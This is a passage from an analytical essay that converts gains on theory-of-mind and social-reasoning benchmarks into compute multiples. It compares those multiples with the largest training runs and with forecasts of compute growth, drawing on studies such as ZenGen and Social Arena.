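They then fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,347 problems in mathematics, programming and imaginative games, with long worked solutions. None of the problems was about social reasoning, yet accuracy rose from 75% to 81% on the easier questions and from 52% to 68% on the harder ones. This is evidence against Kim and colleagues' suggestion that training in mathematical and programming reasoning doesn't carry over to social tasks.

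Finally, Hou and colleagues let the model write a solution, added prompts that guided it to think about the characters' beliefs, and had it continue. That raised the scores to 88% and 77%. Because the starting model belongs to a family with known sizes, these gains can be converted into parameters:

| Questions | Total gain | Worth, by the 7B-to-72B slope | Worth, by the 32B-to-72B slope |
|---|---|---|---|
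| Easier | 13 points | about 4 times | about 6 times |
| Harder | 25 points | about 64 times | about 25,000 times |

If the amount of training text stays the same, these are also multiples of training compute. The figure of 25,000 reflects how slowly scores rise with model size more than how well the method works. Going from 32 to 72 billion parameters added only 2 points on the harder questions, so almost any improvement looks enormous when expressed as model size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the score on these questions fell slightly between 70 and 405 billion parameters, so no compute-equivalent gain can be calculated from that trend.

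The gain also took more compute than 1,347 examples suggest. A Google reasoning model wrote the worked solutions, so the gain relied on compute that someone else had already used, and the second round of thinking added inference compute. The scores for each difficulty level move in steps of 5 points, which suggests about twenty questions per level, although the averages are based on more questions.

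### Training on social examples

Training directly on theory-of-mind questions can raise the scores of much smaller models. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.5%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 92% when they gave it that model's written reasoning, so the reasoning contained information another model could use.

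Models with 3 billion parameters or fewer behaved differently. In one case, accuracy rose from 41% to 79% while responses became 88% shorter. The smallest models often repeated only the final answer or copied the structure of the prompt. Lu and colleagues think these models learned implicit rules or shallow reasoning that produced right answers. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, another 2025 paper on such training, states the same worry in its title. A rule that works for one style of story may fail on another, in which case a compute-equivalent gain measured on the training test would badly overstate the method's value.

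The ZenGen Team's *ZenGen* (2026) gives a better view of how far gains carry over, because it reports five tests. The team looked for kinds of social question on which a model did badly, had larger models write new examples of those kinds with worked reasoning, and trained on them in two stages. Average scores rose by between 4.3 and 7.8 points across four models. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, gained the most, and comparing it with its larger siblings shows what the training was worth on each test:

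| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B | 32B | Worth in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench (emotions) | 54.5% | 70.1% | 62.1% | 63.5% | over 4 times |
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | 66.3% | 78.1% | 72.0% | 74.3% | over 4 times |
| FANToM (conversations) | 79.6% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 82.9% | over 4 times |
| ToMBench (broad theory of mind) | 74.7% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% | about 2.6 times |
| SoMBench (broad social reasoning) | 49.2% | 52.5% | 52.7% | 52.7% | about 1.7 times |

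The last column assumes that the score rises evenly with the logarithm of size between neighbouring models. The gains are smallest on the two broadest tests. One of these is SoMBench, the ZenGen Team's own test, which has 71 kinds of task, including negotiation, lie detection and social norms. Some training examples imitated the formats of existing tests without reusing their questions, so part of the gain on the other tests may come from familiarity with the format.

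The training also lowered some scores. After the first stage, Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 68% on fourth-order belief questions but fell from 90% to 85% on first-order ones. The Maxi story is first-order, so in an estimate based on it, that stage would have a compute-equivalent gain below one.

### Support while the model answers

The ZenGen Team also built Actio, a program that helps a model while it answers, without changing its parameters. Depending on the question, Actio can supply a procedure for that type of problem, a record of what each person saw and believes, a strategy that worked in earlier cases, or facts about social norms. A control layer selects which of these to use and checks the draft answer.

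Actio improved the score in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models and three tests. The average gain was 3.7 points, and the largest was 9.9 points, for Qwen3.6-27B on TactfulToM, a test of white lies and politeness. The only decrease was for Qwen3.7-Plus on Hi-ToM, from 75.0% to 74.25%. In 7 of the 15 comparisons, a single component did better than the full system, so the control layer doesn't always choose well.

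The models answered with their thinking mode off. Some of the support, such as listing what each character saw, is work a reasoning model may already do, so the gain could be smaller for a model that already thinks at length. The ZenGen Team also tested Actio on standard models and not on the ones it had trained, so it is unclear whether the gains from Actio and from training can be combined.

### Progress from year to year

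Effective compute counts better methods as well as larger training runs, so a model that performs as well as one trained with older methods on 100 times the compute has 100 times the effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold per year from all AI progress. The essay is explicitly speculative, and the figure includes growth in actual compute, so the part from better methods must be smaller.

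If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given score each year, they would replace an 11-fold increase in compute in about three and a half years. If they cut it to a third each year, they would do so in just over two years. Both rates are illustrations, and a rate measured on general text or programming might not hold for social tests.

More effective compute can improve some test scores much more than others. A Redwood Research essay estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 1.4 standard deviations of human scores higher on the verbal part of an American graduate admissions test, but only 0.5 higher on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT, a college admissions test.

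### What happens to a fixed-method estimate

If a method's gain applies to the same test and starting model, the extra training compute needed can be divided by that gain. With the same amount of text, OLMo 2 13B would need about 11 times the compute to go from 74.5% on the false-belief passages to people's 82.7%. A method that helped as much on those passages as having 4 times the parameters would lower that to about 2.7 times. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters, the method would also reduce the amount of text needed, so the compute multiple would fall from about 110 to about 7.

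The division assumes that the method helps a larger model as much as a smaller one. ZenGen's training helped the smallest model most, while Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more. So the gain measured at one model size can be larger or smaller than the gain at another.

Thinking time could also cover the whole gap. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning about a 200-token story takes about as much inference compute as an immediate answer from a model with 11 times the parameters. If the smaller model reached the same score by reasoning, the developer would pay no more for each answer and would avoid the larger training run. Neither Trott and colleagues nor Kouwenhoven and colleagues let models reason at length on these passages, so their results don't show whether reasoning can replace the larger model.

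The average score would also not be enough to answer this question, because the stricter target is about 83% on every kind of passage. On the similar stories that Kim and colleagues used, the lower of o3-mini's scores fell from 62.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort. By that standard, the extra thinking moved the model further from the target, so it replaced no training compute.

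## How do these multiples compare with compute already spent?

Some developers may already have used the extra compute that these estimates require. To check, we can convert the multiples into FLOP and compare them with the largest known training runs. If frontier models have passed the FLOP targets, their scores on social-cognitive tests should have reached the predicted levels.

### From multiples to FLOP

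The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Comparable figures for the closed models of 2026 are hard to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but not how much went into any one model.

The starting models are open, so their compute is easier to work out. Ziems and colleagues report that Yi 1.5 34B was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. The token counts for the other two are assumptions based on commonly cited totals, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 14B and 5 trillion for OLMo 2 13B. The Grok 4 figure is a published estimate, and the other FLOP figures are calculated from C = 6 × N × D.

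| Target | Starting model and its compute | Multiple | Compute for the target | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82.7% on the false-belief passages | OLMo 2 13B, 3.9 × 10²³ | 10 to 100 | 4 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 1% to 8% |
| 90% on next choices in one bandit experiment | Qwen2.5 14B, 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 12% |
| 70% on the 2019 round of the panel study | Yi 1.5 34B, 7.3 × 10²³ | over 1,000 | over 7.3 × 10²⁶ | over 1.5 times |

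All three multiples assume the same kind of training text. The first also keeps post-training the same, and the other two assume none.

By these estimates, developers passed the first two targets some time ago. Meta's flagship Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as the upper false-belief figure. But the targets are uncertain because the multiples are. If the false-belief slope is at the low end of its range and text grows in proportion to parameters, the multiple is 13,000 and the target is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the compute used for Grok 4.

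The 83-fold estimate for survey answers in Myanmar has no named starting model, so it gives only a rough upper limit. The base models in that comparison had at most 70 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that training Llama-3 70B took just under 10²⁵ FLOP. If none of the others used more, the target is below about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The estimates based on general text prediction are much further apart. Finnveden's 10²⁷ FLOP is twice Grok 4's compute, while Gwern's 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 1,400 times Grok 4's.

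### Why raw FLOP overstates the starting point

All three starting models were trained on far more text than the usual compute-optimal figure of about 20 tokens per parameter. Yi 1.5 34B had about 106, OLMo 2 13B about 385 and Qwen2.5 14B nearly 1,300. Developers often accept the extra training compute because a small model is cheaper to run. Ziems and colleagues fitted their curve to compute-optimal models, so their multiples should be applied to the compute an optimal model would need to reach the same loss, which is less than these models used.

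The ladder formula from earlier, with separate terms for parameters and text, gives a rough idea of the correction. Suppose that both exponents are 0.3 and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter. A model with r times that ratio then has its reducible loss (the part above the floor E) multiplied by

(r^0.15 + r^(−0.15)) / 2

For Qwen2.5 14B, r is about 64 and the loss is 1.2 times as high as it could be. An optimal model would reach the same loss using 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3.4 times less compute. That lowers the bandit target from 6 × 10²⁵ to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yi is much closer to the best ratio, so its target falls only to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

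Whether a model has already had the extra compute can depend on the correction. In raw FLOP, Meta's flagship used 25 times as much compute as Qwen2.5 14B, which is less than the 40 times needed. After the correction, it used about 80 times as much.

The false-belief estimate doesn't need this correction, because Trott and colleagues fitted their curve to parameters and tokens instead of compute. The lower figure is for a model with about 140 billion parameters trained on the same 5 trillion tokens, which is fairly close to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. The upper figure is for the same model trained on about 53 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal.

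### Converting the multiples to years

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The time a multiple takes is the logarithm of the multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Compute multiple | Years at fourfold growth | Years at fivefold | Years at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
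| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

These periods began years ago, when the world's largest training run used as much compute as the starting model. GPT-4, released in 2023, had already used more than ten times as much as any of the three starting models. At fivefold growth from Grok 4, the panel-study target is about three months away and Gwern's figure is four and a half years away.

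Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if growth had stayed on trend, some developer should have passed the panel-study target before the end of that year. Yet Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026, when fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped releasing the information needed for an estimate. I think the second is at least part of the explanation, but the list isn't enough to confirm that.

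### What could slow the growth

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Run lengths can't grow indefinitely, because a developer that starts a very long run may be overtaken by one that waits for better chips and methods and then starts a shorter run. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else replaced that growth, compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold (5^(2/3) = 2.9). A 40-fold increase would then take 3.4 years instead of 2.3, and a 1,000-fold increase 6.4 instead of 4.3. Epoch AI thinks such a slowdown is possible after 2027, though developers could respond by using more chips or spreading a run across several clusters.

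Developers can get more chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but only to a limited extent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half. If OpenAI acquired all the rest, its compute would grow by a factor of 7 to 10, equal to less than a year and a half of growth at the recent rate. After that, it could grow no faster than chip production. But these shares cover research and inference as well as training, so a developer could also enlarge its biggest training run by reducing other uses of its compute.

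A hypothetical but realistic chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. Reaching the panel-study target in 100 days would take about 210,000 such chips and 300 megawatts. Reaching Gwern's figure in the same time would take 200 million chips and about 280 gigawatts, the output of nearly 300 large power stations. Better chips would reduce both requirements, but probably not a hundredfold within a few years.

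Ziems and colleagues see the amount of text as the bottleneck for the panel study. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train about 2.5 trillion parameters on 49 trillion tokens, almost 14 times as much text as Yi had. At Yi's ratio of tokens to parameters, the run would need about 114 trillion tokens. More web text also wouldn't necessarily contain more about how people's lives turn out.

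### Larger models on the same passages

The most direct test is whether models that used more compute than OLMo 2 13B do better on the same false-belief passages. Of the seven larger models that Trott and colleagues tested, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored highest, at 73.4%. That is about a percentage point below OLMo 2 13B, though Epoch AI estimates that the Llama model used up to about 25 times as much compute.

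On the lower estimate, 10 times the compute should have been enough, so this result counts against that estimate, but not decisively. The estimate assumed all the extra compute would go into parameters, and Llama 3 70B has only about half as many as the target requires. More encouragingly, the answers of all seven models reliably depended on what the character had seen, which was true of only a third of the main sample.

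Trott and colleagues left out closed models, although they think it plausible that the best of them would score higher. This leaves a gap in the evidence because the models with the most compute are mostly closed.

### SoMBench

Newer social tests do include frontier models, but they use other questions. In *ZenGen*, 20 models answered the 3,481 questions of SoMBench, the broad social-reasoning test from the previous section:

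| Model | SoMBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% |

The ranking is consistent with more compute helping, since the frontier models score highest and the Qwen3 models rank in order of size. From 8 to 32 billion parameters, the Qwen3 score rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If that trend continued, a Qwen3 model would need about 105 times as many parameters as the 32B version to match Claude Opus 4.8. Training it on the same amount of text, with the same post-training, would also take about 105 times the compute.

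I wouldn't put much weight on that figure. *ZenGen* reports scores for the same three models in its training experiments that are 3 to 7 points higher and rise only half as fast with size. Those scores give a multiple of about 2,200. The 235B model complicates the estimate further. It uses only 22 billion parameters on each token, so if all the Qwen3 models were trained on the same amount of text, it beat the 32B model with less training compute.

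The ranking doesn't include people, so we can't tell from the 72% how far the best model is from human performance. The scores are also low partly because about half the questions are rewritten versions, and the ZenGen Team favoured rewrites that models got wrong. The best models have less room to improve on older tests such as ToMBench, where the median best score across categories is 90.6%.

The reported averages for SoMBench don't all agree. Weighting the averages for the four question types by the number of questions gives an overall average of about 69%, but the averages for short and long stories are both about 59%. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than their scores.

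One of the models' weakest skills was predicting an action from a character's combined beliefs and desires, which is close to the definition of theory of mind used here. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 52%, and the worst model was only 15 points behind. Judging by the scores, there were about 46 such questions, so that gap is about seven questions. On tracking what two people each think about the other, the gap was 50 points. Whatever separates frontier models from small ones has helped much less with predicting actions than with tracking what people think about each other.

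### Social Arena

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act well in a social situation, which multiple-choice questions don't. It had 15 models play characters in short scenes, such as two former colleagues meeting after one has become much more successful. Each model wrote what its character was thinking and then replied in character. At least three people compared each pair of responses, and the results determined an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players.

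GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest ratings, which were similar, and smaller models such as Qwen3 32B had the lowest. But some models were rated far below others that do about as well on science and programming. Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is largely independent of problem-solving ability. That seems too strong, given that small models did worst, but the results do suggest that a developer can use a lot of compute without getting much of this skill.

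No people competed, so we can't tell from the ratings whether any model acts as well as a person. The study did compare people and models as judges of the responses. On 152 comparisons, individual people matched the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while four recent models matched it 43% to 45% of the time. In the main data, voters preferred the second response 44% of the time. If the 152 comparisons had a similar mix, always choosing the second response would have matched the experts about as often as the models did.

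The models clearly fall short on this task, which involves predicting other people's judgements. But the human figure may be too high. In the main data, the agreement rates imply that two annotators gave the same verdict only about 57% of the time. The models may also use a different threshold for calling both responses good or both poor, which better instructions might correct without extra training compute.

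### What a match or a miss would show

Neither ranking includes the newest models of autumn 2026. If one of them scored 82.7% on the false-belief passages, that would show that the target can be reached, but not that the extra compute was responsible, because the model would also have had different training text and post-training, and perhaps time to reason. Ziems and colleagues say that their curves shouldn't be expected to predict how well reasoning models or models with tools simulate people.

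A miss is similarly ambiguous because post-training could have weakened an ability the model learned from text prediction, such as predicting the distribution of people's answers. Total training compute may also include a lot of reinforcement learning, which the multiples from Ziems and colleagues don't cover.

When a developer releases too little information, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using such an estimate to test whether compute raises scores would be circular.

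A cleaner test would compare two base models from one family with known sizes and nearly the same training text, such as the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. If scores rise 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the larger model should score about 6 points higher on the false-belief passages. Chance variation could easily hide that difference with only 192 passages, so the test would need several times as many, preferably built on new scenarios.
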